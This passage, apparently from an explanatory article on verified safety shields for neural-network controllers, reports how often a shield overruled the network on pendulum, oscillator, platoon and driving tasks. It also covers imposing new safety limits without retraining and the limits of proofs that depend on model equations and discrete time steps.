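| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented all the failures. It overruled the network in about 1.9% of decisions on the oscillator and in less than 0.04% on the other four systems. Deploying the surrogate alone would also have been safe, but it took 2.8 times as long to settle on CartPole and 3.5 times as long in the self-driving task. When a surrogate can't match its teacher's performance, using it as a shield can therefore keep most of that performance. But the combined controller still contains a network that nobody can read, so shielding helps only if the aim is safety.

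A shield can also impose a new safety rule without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues narrowed the pendulum's allowed range from 90° to 30° in either direction, with a similar limit on its speed. The old network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 runs. With a new shield, it never broke them, and the shield intervened in only 414 of five million decisions.

The proof and the shield depend on the same equations. If the real pendulum is heavier than in the model, the invariant may be wrong, and the shield's predictions will be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by including bounded disturbances in the proof, but the user has to choose bounds that are wide enough. They also model time in steps of 0.01 seconds, so their proofs, unlike Wang and Zhu's, don't cover what happens between steps.
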